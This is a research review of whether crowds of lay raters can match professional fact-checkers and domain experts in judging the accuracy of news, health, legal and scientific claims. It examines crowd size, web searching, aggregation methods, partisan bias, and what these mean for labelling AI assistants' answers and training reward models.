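| One journalist | 7.7 raters | 3.4 raters | 3.8 raters |
| Two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 raters | 13.6 raters |
| Three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 raters | more than 54 |

The crowd sizes are fractional because the number of raters varies between articles. A crowd of 7.7 has eight raters on about 70% of the articles and seven on the rest.

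When raters did not search for information, adding more of them soon stopped helping, and even 54 could not match two journalists. By then, most of the remaining error was common to the raters. Searching gave them better information, which improved the best result a crowd could reach.

The estimate that 15.2 raters match three journalists is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 53. The crowd size needed also depended on which professionals the crowd was compared with. For the articles from Allen's collection, matching two of the team's own journalists took 9.1 raters who searched, while matching two of Allen's fact-checkers took 16.2. Searching helped less with political articles. On the 109 in Allen's collection, matching one journalist took 5.8 raters without a search and 5.2 with one, and no crowd of up to 54 matched three journalists.

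Resnick and colleagues offered 50 cents for a rating without research and a dollar for one with it. At those rates, matching one journalist costs about $4, whether with eight raters who do no research or four who do. Matching three journalists costs about $16 and is possible only with raters who do research.

The searchers may also have been better raters to begin with. Everyone had to pass a test on the instructions, which were longer for searchers. Of the people assigned to read only the article, 41% qualified, compared with 28% of those assigned to search. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the searchers may have been more diligent or skilled, and that they cannot separate this effect from the effect of searching. If selection explains the whole gain, a developer could use a demanding entry test instead of paying for searches.

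Facebook funded the study and sponsored the workshops where the teams compared their plans and early findings. Resnick was also a paid consultant to the company until May 2020. Facebook had an interest in showing that cheap crowds could check its content. The researchers' scoring method was stricter than the one Allen and colleagues used in their main analysis, which somewhat reduces this concern.

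Other evidence on searching is mixed. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the study by Godel's team, found in five experiments that searching online to check a false story can make people believe it more (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, 104 people rated misleading videos as somewhat less credible after an internet search than before.

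These findings are compatible if the benefit of a search depends on what there is to find. Resnick's raters searched weeks or months after publication, which gave other journalists time to follow up on the stories. A person who searches on the day a false story appears may find mostly copies of it. Resnick and colleagues also warn that their result may not last, because if platforms came to rely on such ratings, people who spread false stories could plant pages that seem to confirm them.

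### Why the first two studies seem to conflict

Allen's and Godel's results conflict less when both crowds are measured against a fair benchmark, because Allen's crowd also fell short of one fact-checker. But Allen's crowd came close, while Godel's simple crowds were about ten percentage points behind. Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the remaining gap may be due to the choice of articles, the timing, or whether raters saw the whole article.

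Resnick's data allow a partial test of whether the choice of articles explains why Godel's crowds fell short. On 98 articles from Godel's low-quality sites, two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.47, compared with 0.65 over all the articles. A single lay rater who only read the article correlated with a journalist at 0.28, compared with 0.46. Matching one journalist took 16.5 such raters, about twice as many as for the full set, so these articles were harder for lay people even relative to journalists. But Godel's largest crowds had 25 raters, more than the 16.5 needed here, so the choice of articles alone probably does not explain the shortfall.

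Allen's articles may also have been easier because each had a factual claim in the headline or lede, so raters knew what to judge. An article can mislead without such a claim, for instance through a question that invites the wrong answer. But Allen and colleagues found that their crowds performed much better on headlines from an earlier study, which researchers had picked by hand. Their own set was thus harder than those in much of the academic literature, even if it was easier than Godel's. They also could not inspect how Facebook had chosen the articles, and they mention that the company may have deliberately supplied easy ones.

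Seeing the full article is a less likely explanation. Godel's raters read the full text and did worse than Allen's raters, who saw only the top of the article. Yet Resnick's raters also opened the full article, and eight of them were enough to match one journalist. Resnick and colleagues conclude that more information generally improves lay judgments, but their study differed in many other ways from Allen's, whose raters read headlines, so the comparison between them is limited.

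That leaves timing as a strong candidate. Many of Allen's articles were months or years old when people rated them, so the facts were often well established. Godel's raters judged stories that perhaps nobody had checked yet. None of the three teams measured the effect of timing by having people rate the same article both early and late under otherwise identical conditions. For training an AI assistant, late ratings are often good enough, because a developer can wait before labelling an answer. Waiting doesn't help when the developer wants to know today whether the assistant is answering users' questions about this morning's news accurately.

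The raters also differed. Godel's team recruited theirs through a survey firm. Resnick's raters had passed a test on the instructions and answered at least two of four knowledge questions correctly. Resnick's team also asked them to predict other raters' opinions and warned that they could lose the work if their predictions were too far off. These measures may have made Resnick's raters unusually careful.

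A new experiment could separate these explanations, but no direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers still rely on the original finding. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites Allen and colleagues for the view that a small, politically balanced crowd can match professionals on contested political news. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) says that groups of twelve lay people have comparable accuracy, but adds that practical use has revealed problems that controlled experiments missed. Under the fairer scoring, both claims are too strong. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a favorable review of the evidence, shares authors with Allen's study, so it is not independent confirmation.

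### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

The teams also combined ratings differently. Allen's and Resnick's teams averaged scores on a seven-point scale, while Godel's team used simple rules such as taking the most popular verdict. A separate series of experiments suggests that how ratings are combined matters more than the number of points on the scale.

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, took 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones, spread evenly across the fact-checkers' levels of truth. Ten American crowd workers judged each statement on a three-level scale, another ten on a six-level scale, and another ten on a slider from 0 to 100. All of them had to supply a link as evidence, and they searched with an engine that left out the websites where the fact-checkers had published their verdicts.

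The number of levels on the rating scale made little difference to how well the crowd agreed with the experts, but a coarser scale was easier to use. Of the workers who began the task, 35% completed it with three levels and 25% with the slider.

The method of aggregation had a clearer effect, and averages worked better than medians or majority votes. Roitero and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose four raters call one statement an outright lie and six call it false, while six raters call another statement false and four call it true. The most common answer and the median are "false" for both statements. But if the six levels run from 0 for a lie to 5 for true, with "false" as 1, the averages are 0.6 and 2.6. The average reflects the four raters who thought the second statement was true. Majority voting also tended to rate false statements as too truthful, which the researchers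 did not see with averages.

Even the crowd's average ratings did not reproduce the experts' finer distinctions. The crowd gave nearly the same ratings to statements PolitiFact had rated "false" and those in its worst category, "pants on fire". When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, the crowd's average ratings for the truer and falser halves differed clearly on every scale. They conclude that crowds can separate true statements from false ones with good accuracy, but do less well on partly true statements. Assistants' answers are often partly true, with a correct main point and a wrong detail.

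The workers agreed with each other very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement read like kappa) between 0.07 and 0.13. Roitero and colleagues also compared the average ratings of the same statements on different scales and found correlations of only about 0.35 to 0.6. They took this as a sign that people judge a statement differently when the scale changes.

Noise alone would produce almost the same figures. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two raters, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the averages of two groups of ten will correlate at between 0.41 and 0.60, even if both groups use the same scale. Ten raters were too few for such noisy judgments. With a correlation of 0.1 between raters, a crowd would need about 140 people to reach the 0.94 that Resnick's searchers reached with 18. Researchers therefore have to measure how much raters agree before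 they reuse a crowd size that worked for a different task or pool of raters.

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), Soprano, Roitero and colleagues had new raters judge the same 180 statements on a five-point scale, and found similar agreement with the experts. These raters tended to agree with statements, including false ones, although the wording of the scale may have encouraged this. If the tendency is real, it is an error the raters share, which is another reason to use expert verdicts when setting the cutoff between true and false.

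The raters also judged seven qualities of each statement, including correctness, precision and how easy it was to understand. Their average correctness ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of overall truthfulness (0.86 for the American statements), while their ratings of how easy a statement was to understand correlated much less. This suggests that lay raters can distinguish clarity from truth to some extent when asked about each separately. But the researchers had expert verdicts only for overall truthfulness, so they could not check whether the crowd's ratings of the seven qualities were right.

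## Political disagreement among raters

Politics can make a crowd's ratings differ from the experts' in several ways. Political articles may be harder for everyone to judge, raters may believe their own side too readily, and one side may agree with the experts less than the other does. Most of the crowds in the news experiments gave opposing sides equal weight, but that addresses only part of the problem.

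### Hard articles and partisan raters

Experts also agree less about political articles. The ratings of the fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues correlated at 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on others. For the journalists who worked for Resnick and colleagues, the correlation was 0.60 on the same political articles and 0.65 on everything they rated. Lay raters who searched for evidence correlated with a journalist at 0.43 on the political articles in Allen's collection and 0.53 across all of its articles.

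None of this shows partisanship, since a vague claim about a budget can divide people who vote the same way. To look for partisanship, Resnick's team averaged the ratings of 18 liberals and of 18 conservatives for each article, and then correlated the two sets of averages:

| Articles | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
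| Allen's collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Allen's collection, non-political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Godel's low-quality sites | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Liberals and conservatives disagreed mostly about politics, and evidence brought them closer together. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.82 without research and 0.90 with shared links. Less noise in the averages could explain part of this rise, but the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that this part is small. Given how well individual raters agreed, two groups of 18 with the same underlying opinions would correlate at about 0.93 without research and 0.95 with shared links. Dividing the observed correlations by these limits gives 0.88 and 0.95, so the two sides' opinions did converge.

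These correlations don't show that anyone favored their own side. Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias directly in Argentina in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians*, which Meta partly funded. They recruited 180 people, half supporters of the main center-left party and half supporters of the main center-right one. Everyone judged 20 statements by politicians, ten from each side, and five of each ten were true according to the fact-checking agency Chequeado.

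On average, participants called three more of their own side's statements true than of the other side's. They judged about 12 of the 20 statements correctly. They were about equally accurate on both sides' statements, because believing one's own side too readily produces right answers on its true statements as well as wrong answers on its false ones. A rater's overall accuracy can therefore hide a strong bias.

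### What a balanced crowd cancels

Allen and colleagues expect partisan bias in ratings to be symmetric, so that it cancels out in a balanced crowd. The review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* relies on the same idea. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review argues that Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to flag the other side's content, and that these tendencies essentially offset each other.

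The Argentine averages show how this could work. Suppose people call 75% of their own side's true statements true and 55% of its false ones true, compared with 45% and 25% for the other side's. These rates match the 60% accuracy and the three extra "true" answers. The majority of a large crowd from one party would then get half the statements wrong, accepting its own side's false statements and rejecting the other side's true ones. In a large balanced crowd, 60% would call each true statement true and 40% would call each false one true, so the majority would always be right.

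Espina Mairal's actual crowds did worse than that. Even the best ones, drawn equally from left-wing and right-wing participants, leveled off at slightly above 75% accuracy. They misjudged roughly the same quarter of the statements each time because most people on both sides combined were wrong about them, which political balance can't correct.

The symmetry also has to hold for each article. Suppose a share w of the crowd leans left and makes a partisan error of a on an article, while the rest make an error of b, and everyone shares a further error s. The error of the crowd's average is then

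s + w·a + (1 − w)·b

When a crowd has equal numbers of raters from each side, their partisan errors cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in direction. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale. If one side gives it a 5 and the other a 3, the average is right, but if the other side gives it a 1, the average is 3. If one side is correct and the other is off by two points, a balanced crowd is off by one point, and a crowd drawn only from the correct side would do better. Errors that cancel on average across many articles don't help much, because each article gets its own label.

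If two factions have equal and opposite biases of size a, and the larger faction makes up a share w of the raters, the unweighted average rating is off by (2w − 1)·a. That is 8% of the original bias in a crowd split 54 to 46, but 60% in a crowd split 80 to 20. Allen and colleagues note that the two American factions are about equal in size, and warn that elsewhere a majority could rate false claims about an ethnic minority as true. A representative crowd would not prevent this, because it would have the same majority. Giving each faction equal weight would prevent it if their biases are symmetric, but someone would have to decide which factions to count, which is harder in a country with six parties than in one with two.

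A developer can also weight ratings with a statistical model to correct for an unrepresentative rater pool, since online workers often lean left. *Mapping the Risk of Spreading Fake-News via Wisdom-of-the-Crowd & MrP* combines crowd ratings with multilevel regression and poststratification (MrP), a method from opinion polling. The model estimates how each type of person would rate an item, then weights those estimates by each type's share of the population. If two-thirds of a pool are Democrats who give an article a 5, and the rest are Republicans who give it a 2, the plain average is 4. For an electorate split evenly between the parties, the weighted average is 3.5. This is still an estimate of the population's opinion, which may be wrong.

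Another approach is to reduce the bias before averaging. In the Argentine experiment, some participants discussed their disagreements with a supporter of the other party for a minute per statement. This cut their bias roughly in half and made them more accurate, while talking to someone from their own party left the bias unchanged. Crowds of people who had talked to their own side became slightly less accurate. In a second experiment with 240 people, just seeing how a majority of the other side had answered improved accuracy. Simoiu's team found that showing people the most popular answers made a crowd's answers worse, so it probably matters whose answers people see.

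### Which traits predict error

Party is only one of the traits that might make a rater less accurate. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) first searched for patterns in ratings that Soprano's team had collected from 200 American workers. Workers who were Republican or very conservative overestimated the truth of statements more than others did. Workers, especially Republicans, also showed a slight tendency to overrate statements from their own party. Since workers overrated statements in general, the average worker was therefore more accurate about statements from other parties than about those from their own.

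The researchers then registered seven hypotheses in advance and tested them on 302 new workers. This time, neither a worker's party nor a match between the worker's party and the speaker's significantly predicted overestimation. This is only weak evidence that party doesn't matter, because a third of the statements came from Australian politicians, whose parties probably meant little to American workers.

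The more workers liked a politician, the more they overestimated the truth of that politician's statements (a correlation of 0.25), and they underestimated the truth of statements by politicians they disliked. Draws and colleagues recommend hiding the speaker's name where possible. An assistant's answers usually have no politician's name to hide, but they can still favor a side that the rater likes.

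Confident workers were less accurate than others, so a developer should be careful about giving confident raters more weight. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, workers with a stronger belief in science also made larger errors. This pattern appeared only after adjusting for other traits and may not be meaningful. Trust in politics and performance on reasoning puzzles did not significantly predict error, although puzzle scores were related to accuracy in Allen's data.

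The clearest result was again that workers overestimated how true statements were, by an average of a third of a level on a three-level scale (false, in between, true). Some of this may come from a habit of agreeing with statements on a form, which could also explain why 53% of the same group favored a wall on the southern border although 53% called themselves Democrats. Workers of all parties overestimated, so balancing the crowd by party would not remove the error.

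*Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* proposes that political motives and the wish to be accurate operate separately, in which case more politically motivated people may often be more accurate. Someone who wants to discredit the other side has a reason to look for real errors in what it says. This fits the first of Draws's datasets, where suspicion of other parties partly offset a general readiness to believe. But part of the evidence comes from X's Community Notes, where people choose which posts to check, unlike paid raters.

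### Greater error on one side, or a lean among the experts

Liberals agreed with the experts more than conservatives did in both American experiments that compared them. In Allen's data, Democrats' ratings matched the fact-checkers' significantly better than Republicans' did, even on non-political articles. Resnick and colleagues calculated how many raters from each side it took to match one expert, with at most 18 available per side:

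| Articles and experts | Raters | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles, four journalists | Liberal | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| | Conservative | more than 18 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Political articles, four journalists | Liberal | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| | Conservative | more than 18 | more than 18 | more than 18 |
| Allen's collection, four journalists | Liberal | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
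| | Conservative | more than 18 | 6.8 | more than 18 |
| Allen's collection, three fact-checkers | Liberal | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| | Conservative | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 |

These figures could mean that conservative raters made more errors, or that the experts lean left and liberals agree with them partly because they share a bias. The ratings alone can't settle which is right, because they could look the same either way. Suppose liberals and journalists each give an article an average of 5, and conservatives give it a 3. If the article deserves a 5, the conservatives are wrong. If it deserves a 3, the liberals and journalists are wrong. If it deserves a 4, all three averages are off by one point.

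Resnick and colleagues note that if ideology contributes to liberal raters' errors, the journalists' ratings must contain a similar bias, since the two groups' ratings are close. That closeness doesn't imply bias in the journalists' ratings if liberals err only because they lack expertise.

The last four rows of the table show that the gap depends partly on which experts set the standard. The gap is much smaller with the fact-checkers as the standard than with the journalists, even though the lay raters and articles are the same and the two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.81. With the fact-checkers, the number of conservatives needed to match one expert fell, while the number of liberals rose. The fact-checkers agreed with one another slightly less than the journalists did (0.62, compared with 0.67), which probably made one fact-checker easier to match, but that should have lowered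 both numbers. So the journalists' ratings were closer to the liberal raters' than the fact-checkers' were, though we can't tell from this which panel was closer to the truth.

Republicans' lower agreement with fact-checkers on non-political articles is some evidence that they made more errors, because a left-leaning fact-checker has less reason to misjudge a crime story than a political one. But Allen's sample was not nationally representative, and the authors urge caution about its partisan differences. Distrust of mainstream news outlets could also affect ratings on any subject.

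The same ambiguity affects the public argument about fact-checking. Stray and Sneider (2025) recount in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics* that Mark Zuckerberg cited the perception that fact-checkers are biased when Meta ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025. David Rand, one of Allen's co-authors, tells MIT Sloan that platforms sanctioned pro-Trump conservatives more often than pro-Biden liberals, but that this is not evidence of biased fact-checkers. A neutral checker would also flag one group more often if that group shared more false content.

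To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test raters on claims that can be settled without a fact-checker's judgment, such as predictions whose outcomes are now known or statements about official figures. If conservatives did worse on those too, the more likely explanation would be that they make more errors.

Developers should be wary of choosing raters by how well they agree with experts, because this can amount to choosing them by party. Choosing raters this way can save money because fewer are needed. Among raters who searched, about seven liberals matched three journalists, while a mixed crowd needed 15. In Allen's data, an all-Democrat crowd of 26 was not significantly better than a balanced one, but Democrats needed about half as many raters as a balanced crowd to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. Allen and colleagues chose not to pay raters for agreeing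 with the fact-checkers, since this would have opened the crowd to the same charge of bias that fact-checkers face.

### Political lean in reward models trained on truth

A reward model might not be politically neutral even if its raters are balanced and its experts neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The four training datasets contained facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

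Across three model sizes and four datasets, left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left. Open-source reward models trained on ordinary preference labels also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the datasets, but this made up at most about 2% of them, and the lean remained after it was removed. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared some feature of style, such as more negations. To check this, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets.

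The left lean of the truth-trained models does not establish that the truth leans left. The lean was strongest on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about values. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty, and the additional lean on climate change, where the facts are clearest, was not statistically significant. An AI wrote the political statements and may have phrased one side's views more persuasively.

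The results also do not show that training on truth caused the political lean. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training often shifts language models' scores on political questionnaires, regardless of what the training data are about. It tested text-generating models, not reward models, but the finding suggests a comparison with models trained on labels unrelated to truth, which Fulay and colleagues did not make. The lean may also come from pretraining, before the models were trained on the labels, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indicates.

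Later work shows that finished assistants still tend to lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in extended role-play, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not significantly. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models gave more left-libertarian answers, which resembles the effect of size in Fulay's results. These assistants went through many kinds of training, so their lean can't be traced to correctness labels. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean to the goals of alignment training, which it says rest on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles.

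A more direct test of the raters' influence would be to train one reward model on liberals' accuracy ratings of a set of articles and another on conservatives' ratings of the same articles. If both models leaned equally far left, the raters' politics could not explain the lean, and balancing the number of liberal and conservative raters would not remove it.

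## Subjects that need specialist knowledge

A rater can be politically neutral and still not know whether a claim about sea temperatures or drug doses is right. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared lay raters with two kinds of expert on 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, a subject on which scientists largely agree. Three climate scientists rated the credibility of every article on a five-point scale, as did three experienced journalists who did not specialize in science. The lay raters were 49 students from journalism and media schools and 26 freelancers from Upwork, an online labor market.

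With 15 raters from either lay group, the average ratings correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only about 0.72 with the scientists'. Adding ten more raters did not bring the crowd's ratings closer to the scientists'. The journalism students did slightly worse than the freelancers.

The scientists also disagreed with each other. Each one's ratings correlated with those of the other two at 0.62 to 0.72. The same calculation as for Allen's fact-checkers suggests that a fourth scientist would have correlated with the average of the three at roughly 0.72 to 0.77, so the crowd did almost as well as one more scientist. The three journalists together reached only 0.77, so their newsroom experience gave them little advantage over the crowd in matching the scientists' ratings.

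However, a panel of scientists would keep improving as it grew, while the crowd had already leveled off. Because the three scientists' ratings were noisy, even a perfect crowd would have reached only a little over 0.9. Most of the gap between 0.72 and that limit must come from views that the lay raters shared with each other but not with the scientists.

### Judging the publisher or the evidence

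The experts wrote 147 short explanations of their ratings, and the two professions emphasized different things. Journalists mentioned the publication's reputation far more than anything else. One called The Hill a "crappy publication" but still thought its well-known name made an article more credible. Scientists most often mentioned evidence, such as whether the article cited a sound study or quoted experts. They also drew on their own knowledge, as when one who studied satellite imagery recognized the research behind an article as poor and "repeatedly debunked".

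These habits sometimes led the two groups to different ratings. All three journalists gave a BBC article the top rating of 5, and all three scientists gave it a 3. One objection was that the word "hothouse" in the headline suggested a runaway warming that cannot happen on Earth. The scientists rated an article in the Daily Wire, a right-leaning outlet, more favorably than the journalists did because it described an academic study reasonably well.

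Most readers already have an opinion of the BBC, but they need some climate physics to see what is wrong with "hothouse". Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that this is why lay raters agreed more with the journalists than with the scientists. They analyzed only the experts' reasons, so the explanation is an inference, but another of their results fits it. On the 24 articles from politically centrist outlets, agreement among the journalists fell from 0.83 to 0.14 (Krippendorff's alpha), and agreement within each lay group fell from between 0.4 and 0.5 to about 0.1. The scientists' agreement fell too, but only to 0.33. Agreement would also have dropped if the centrist articles were all of similar quality, but the scientists, who relied least on reputation, still agreed the most on these articles, where reputation was of little help.

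An assistant's answer has no publisher, so raters lose the cue that probably helped them most in this experiment. A developer could instead ask them about simpler signs of quality, which the researchers tested with four questions about headlines and summaries. Lay raters agreed most about how emotional a headline was (an alpha of about 0.5), but their answers had little relation to the experts' credibility ratings. They agreed least about whether the headline represented the article fairly (below 0.2), although their answers to this question predicted the experts' ratings best. As in Resnick's data, agreement among raters was a poor guide to accuracy.

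### Health claims during the pandemic

Lay crowds have done very well on some health claims. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023), 8,527 social media users rated the accuracy of headlines about COVID-19. Each person saw ten true and ten false headlines from a set of 45. In almost every country, the average of 15 ratings ranked a true headline above a false one more than 90% of the time. With ten ratings, it did so at least 80% of the time in all 16 countries.

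The researchers chose headlines that were clearly true or clearly false, using sources such as the World Health Organization's list of myths about the virus. Their results are therefore best compared with those for the articles on which Allen's fact-checkers were unanimous, where the American crowd did about as well. The results show that a medical subject does not in itself prevent lay raters from judging accuracy, but they provide little evidence about claims that are partly right.

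In *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) tested lay raters on 60 PolitiFact statements about COVID-19, including some that need specialist knowledge. They chose ten statements from each of PolitiFact's six levels of truth and had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each one. The workers had to search for evidence, supply a link and explain their rating. Individual workers matched PolitiFact's exact level between 13% and 21% of the time, depending on their political views, while guessing would give 17%.

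Averaging helped but did not recover the finer distinctions. The crowd's average ratings did not differ significantly between neighboring levels, such as "half-true" and "mostly-true", or between levels two steps apart. They differed reliably between levels at least three steps apart, and when the researchers merged the six levels into three or two. With only ten statements per level, the tests could have missed small differences, but politicians' statements had produced the same pattern.

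The crowd succeeded partly because workers often found a professional fact-checker's verdict. The search engine hid PolitiFact's own pages but not those of other fact-checkers, and Snopes alone supplied about 12% of the links that workers gave as evidence. A rater cannot find such a verdict when checking an assistant's reply to a question that nobody has asked before.

The researchers repeated the task with new workers in June, July and August 2020. The ratings got worse, although the researchers had expected them to improve as the facts became better known. On the 24 statements that crowds misjudged most consistently, 15% of the answers in May were noise, meaning that the link was irrelevant to the statement and the written reason explained nothing. By August the share was 75%. Workers who returned for a second round did better than newcomers, and their errors stayed about the same size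 however old the statement was.

Godel's crowds may have done badly because they judged stories within three days of publication. Waiting a few extra months brought no gain in this study, but even its first round took place at least several weeks after the statements appeared, so it doesn't show how raters would have done in the first few days. The study does show that a pool of raters can deteriorate within weeks, so a developer who has measured how many raters match an expert needs to keep measuring.

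### Questions that a web search does not settle

A lay rater can look up pandemic rumors online. Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that searching the web would not be enough to answer them. Specialists wrote the questions, and highly skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer them with unrestricted access to the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on average and were right 34% of the time.

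Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the non-experts did about as well as someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest. People with, or studying for, a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

These are individual scores, and a vote could do better or worse. In a large group, the right answer would win if 22% of the non-experts chose each of the three wrong options, but a wrong option would win if 40% chose it. The average score does not show which case is more common.

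AI models have since scored far higher than both groups. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had not. By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking with 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores had reached a ceiling.

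Suppose a developer asked people like GPQA's non-experts to label the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time. A rater who is right 34% of the time works out an answer to each question and marks the model "incorrect" whenever the two differ. If the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's, the rater will mark about two-thirds of the answers as incorrect. About 94% of those marks will be wrong, so a reward model trained on these labels would learn very little about science.

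### Medical and legal advice

Raters of an assistant's advice have an easier job in one respect, because they only need to judge an existing answer, but they also have more chances to be swayed by how it reads. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the lay readers who accepted most of the low-accuracy AI answers also reported understanding the AI answers better than the doctors' (about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0), although the two did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. Readers were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' advice.

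Newer models have not removed the gap between lay and professional judgments. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians and ten lay people read answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate. The lay people rated all three models about equally well on trustworthiness, ease of understanding and usefulness for deciding what to do. They did not rate accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about correctness labels.

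In the same study, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, which is a reason to be careful with such substitutes. But for Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings. Both patterns are tentative because there were so few raters. A reward model trained on ease of understanding could still push an assistant away from accuracy on some questions.

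Lay ratings can also be too uniform for a reward model to learn from them which answers are better. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten Italian patients judged ChatGPT's answers trustworthy in every case, while experts' average accuracy scores varied by scenario from 3.7 to 4.3.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested lay people in Britain on legal advice about traffic, planning and property. One case concerned a neighbor who seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer cited section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and the language model cited section 196. Anyone can find both sections online, but it takes legal training to know which one governs the case.

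When participants did not know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on the language model's than on the lawyers'. A second experiment with new participants found the same. In a third, participants could tell the two sources apart more often than chance, so the preference does not seem to depend on mistaking the model for a lawyer. The experiments measured willingness to act, which is closer to a preference label than to a correctness label.

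The most encouraging medical results come from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), in which 115 people were asked directly whether a chatbot's advice was accurate. The advice concerned chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever, and was wrong in five of 15 cases. Depending on the case, 42% to 77% of participants rejected the wrong advice and 11% to 36% accepted it, while 62% to 87% accepted the correct advice.

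Many individuals therefore missed errors, but every correct piece of advice won more agreement than any wrong one, so ranking the cases by the share of people who agreed would separate correct advice from wrong perfectly. However, the health problems were familiar, an AI had written the wrong advice on request, and the researchers, not clinicians, decided what counted as wrong. Shekar's team had simply put patients' questions to a model, so that model's low-accuracy answers are probably closer to the mistakes that developers need raters to catch.

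Even people with training may find it much easier to choose between answers than to find the errors in them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as beginner, advanced and expert, compared 70 answers by physicians to questions about medication with 70 by a chatbot. They preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of cases, with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.94). But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and the alpha for error detection was only 0.49. High agreement on preference labels therefore doesn't guarantee reliable correctness labels for the same answers.

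### What makes a claim easier for lay raters

The most direct evidence comes from 24 COVID-19 statements that crowds kept getting wrong. Roitero and colleagues read what the workers had written about them and sorted the errors by cause, with some statements in more than one group. For four statements, workers found nothing relevant and guessed. One reason was that newer stories had displaced the evidence in search results. For example, after truck drivers' trouble getting meals at fast-food restaurants was solved, searches turned up stories about a shortage of drivers. For four statements, workers found evidence that covered only part of the claim.

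Workers often misjudged statements even when they had the evidence. On 13 of the 24 statements, they judged only part of the claim or went by how plausible it sounded. Most of these workers had found a fact-check with the correct verdict but adjusted their rating to fit their own opinion. Searchable evidence therefore helps only if raters defer to it, which may be harder when a claim concerns their own lives.

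One of the misjudged statements required close attention to medical terms, and a rater who does not know the terms cannot tell what to search for. Familiar words make a claim easier to check, but they also make raters more comfortable accepting a wrong answer, as Shekar's readers seem to have done. Plain language should improve lay ratings most when raters also have something to check the answer against.

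Lay raters are also more reliable when the facts are settled. Five of the misjudged statements made alarming claims that were hard to prove or disprove, mostly about how the virus spreads and how long it survives. Most workers found fact-checks that rejected these claims but chose a rating in the middle of the scale. Some reasoned that it was safer to assume the worst, which may be a sensible precaution but produces a wrong correctness label. Similarly, the further apart the journalists and scientists were on a climate article, the more the Upwork raters disagreed among themselves.

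The effect of popular misconceptions is the least tested. Arechar and colleagues found that people in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as people in the United Kingdom, while belief in the true ones varied much less between countries. A cutoff between true and false that works for British raters would therefore probably let more falsehoods through in India, even if the Indian crowd still ranks most headlines correctly. None of these studies compared common misconceptions with equally technical errors that few people believe, but Condorcet's theorem suggests that a large crowd would have more trouble with the misconceptions.

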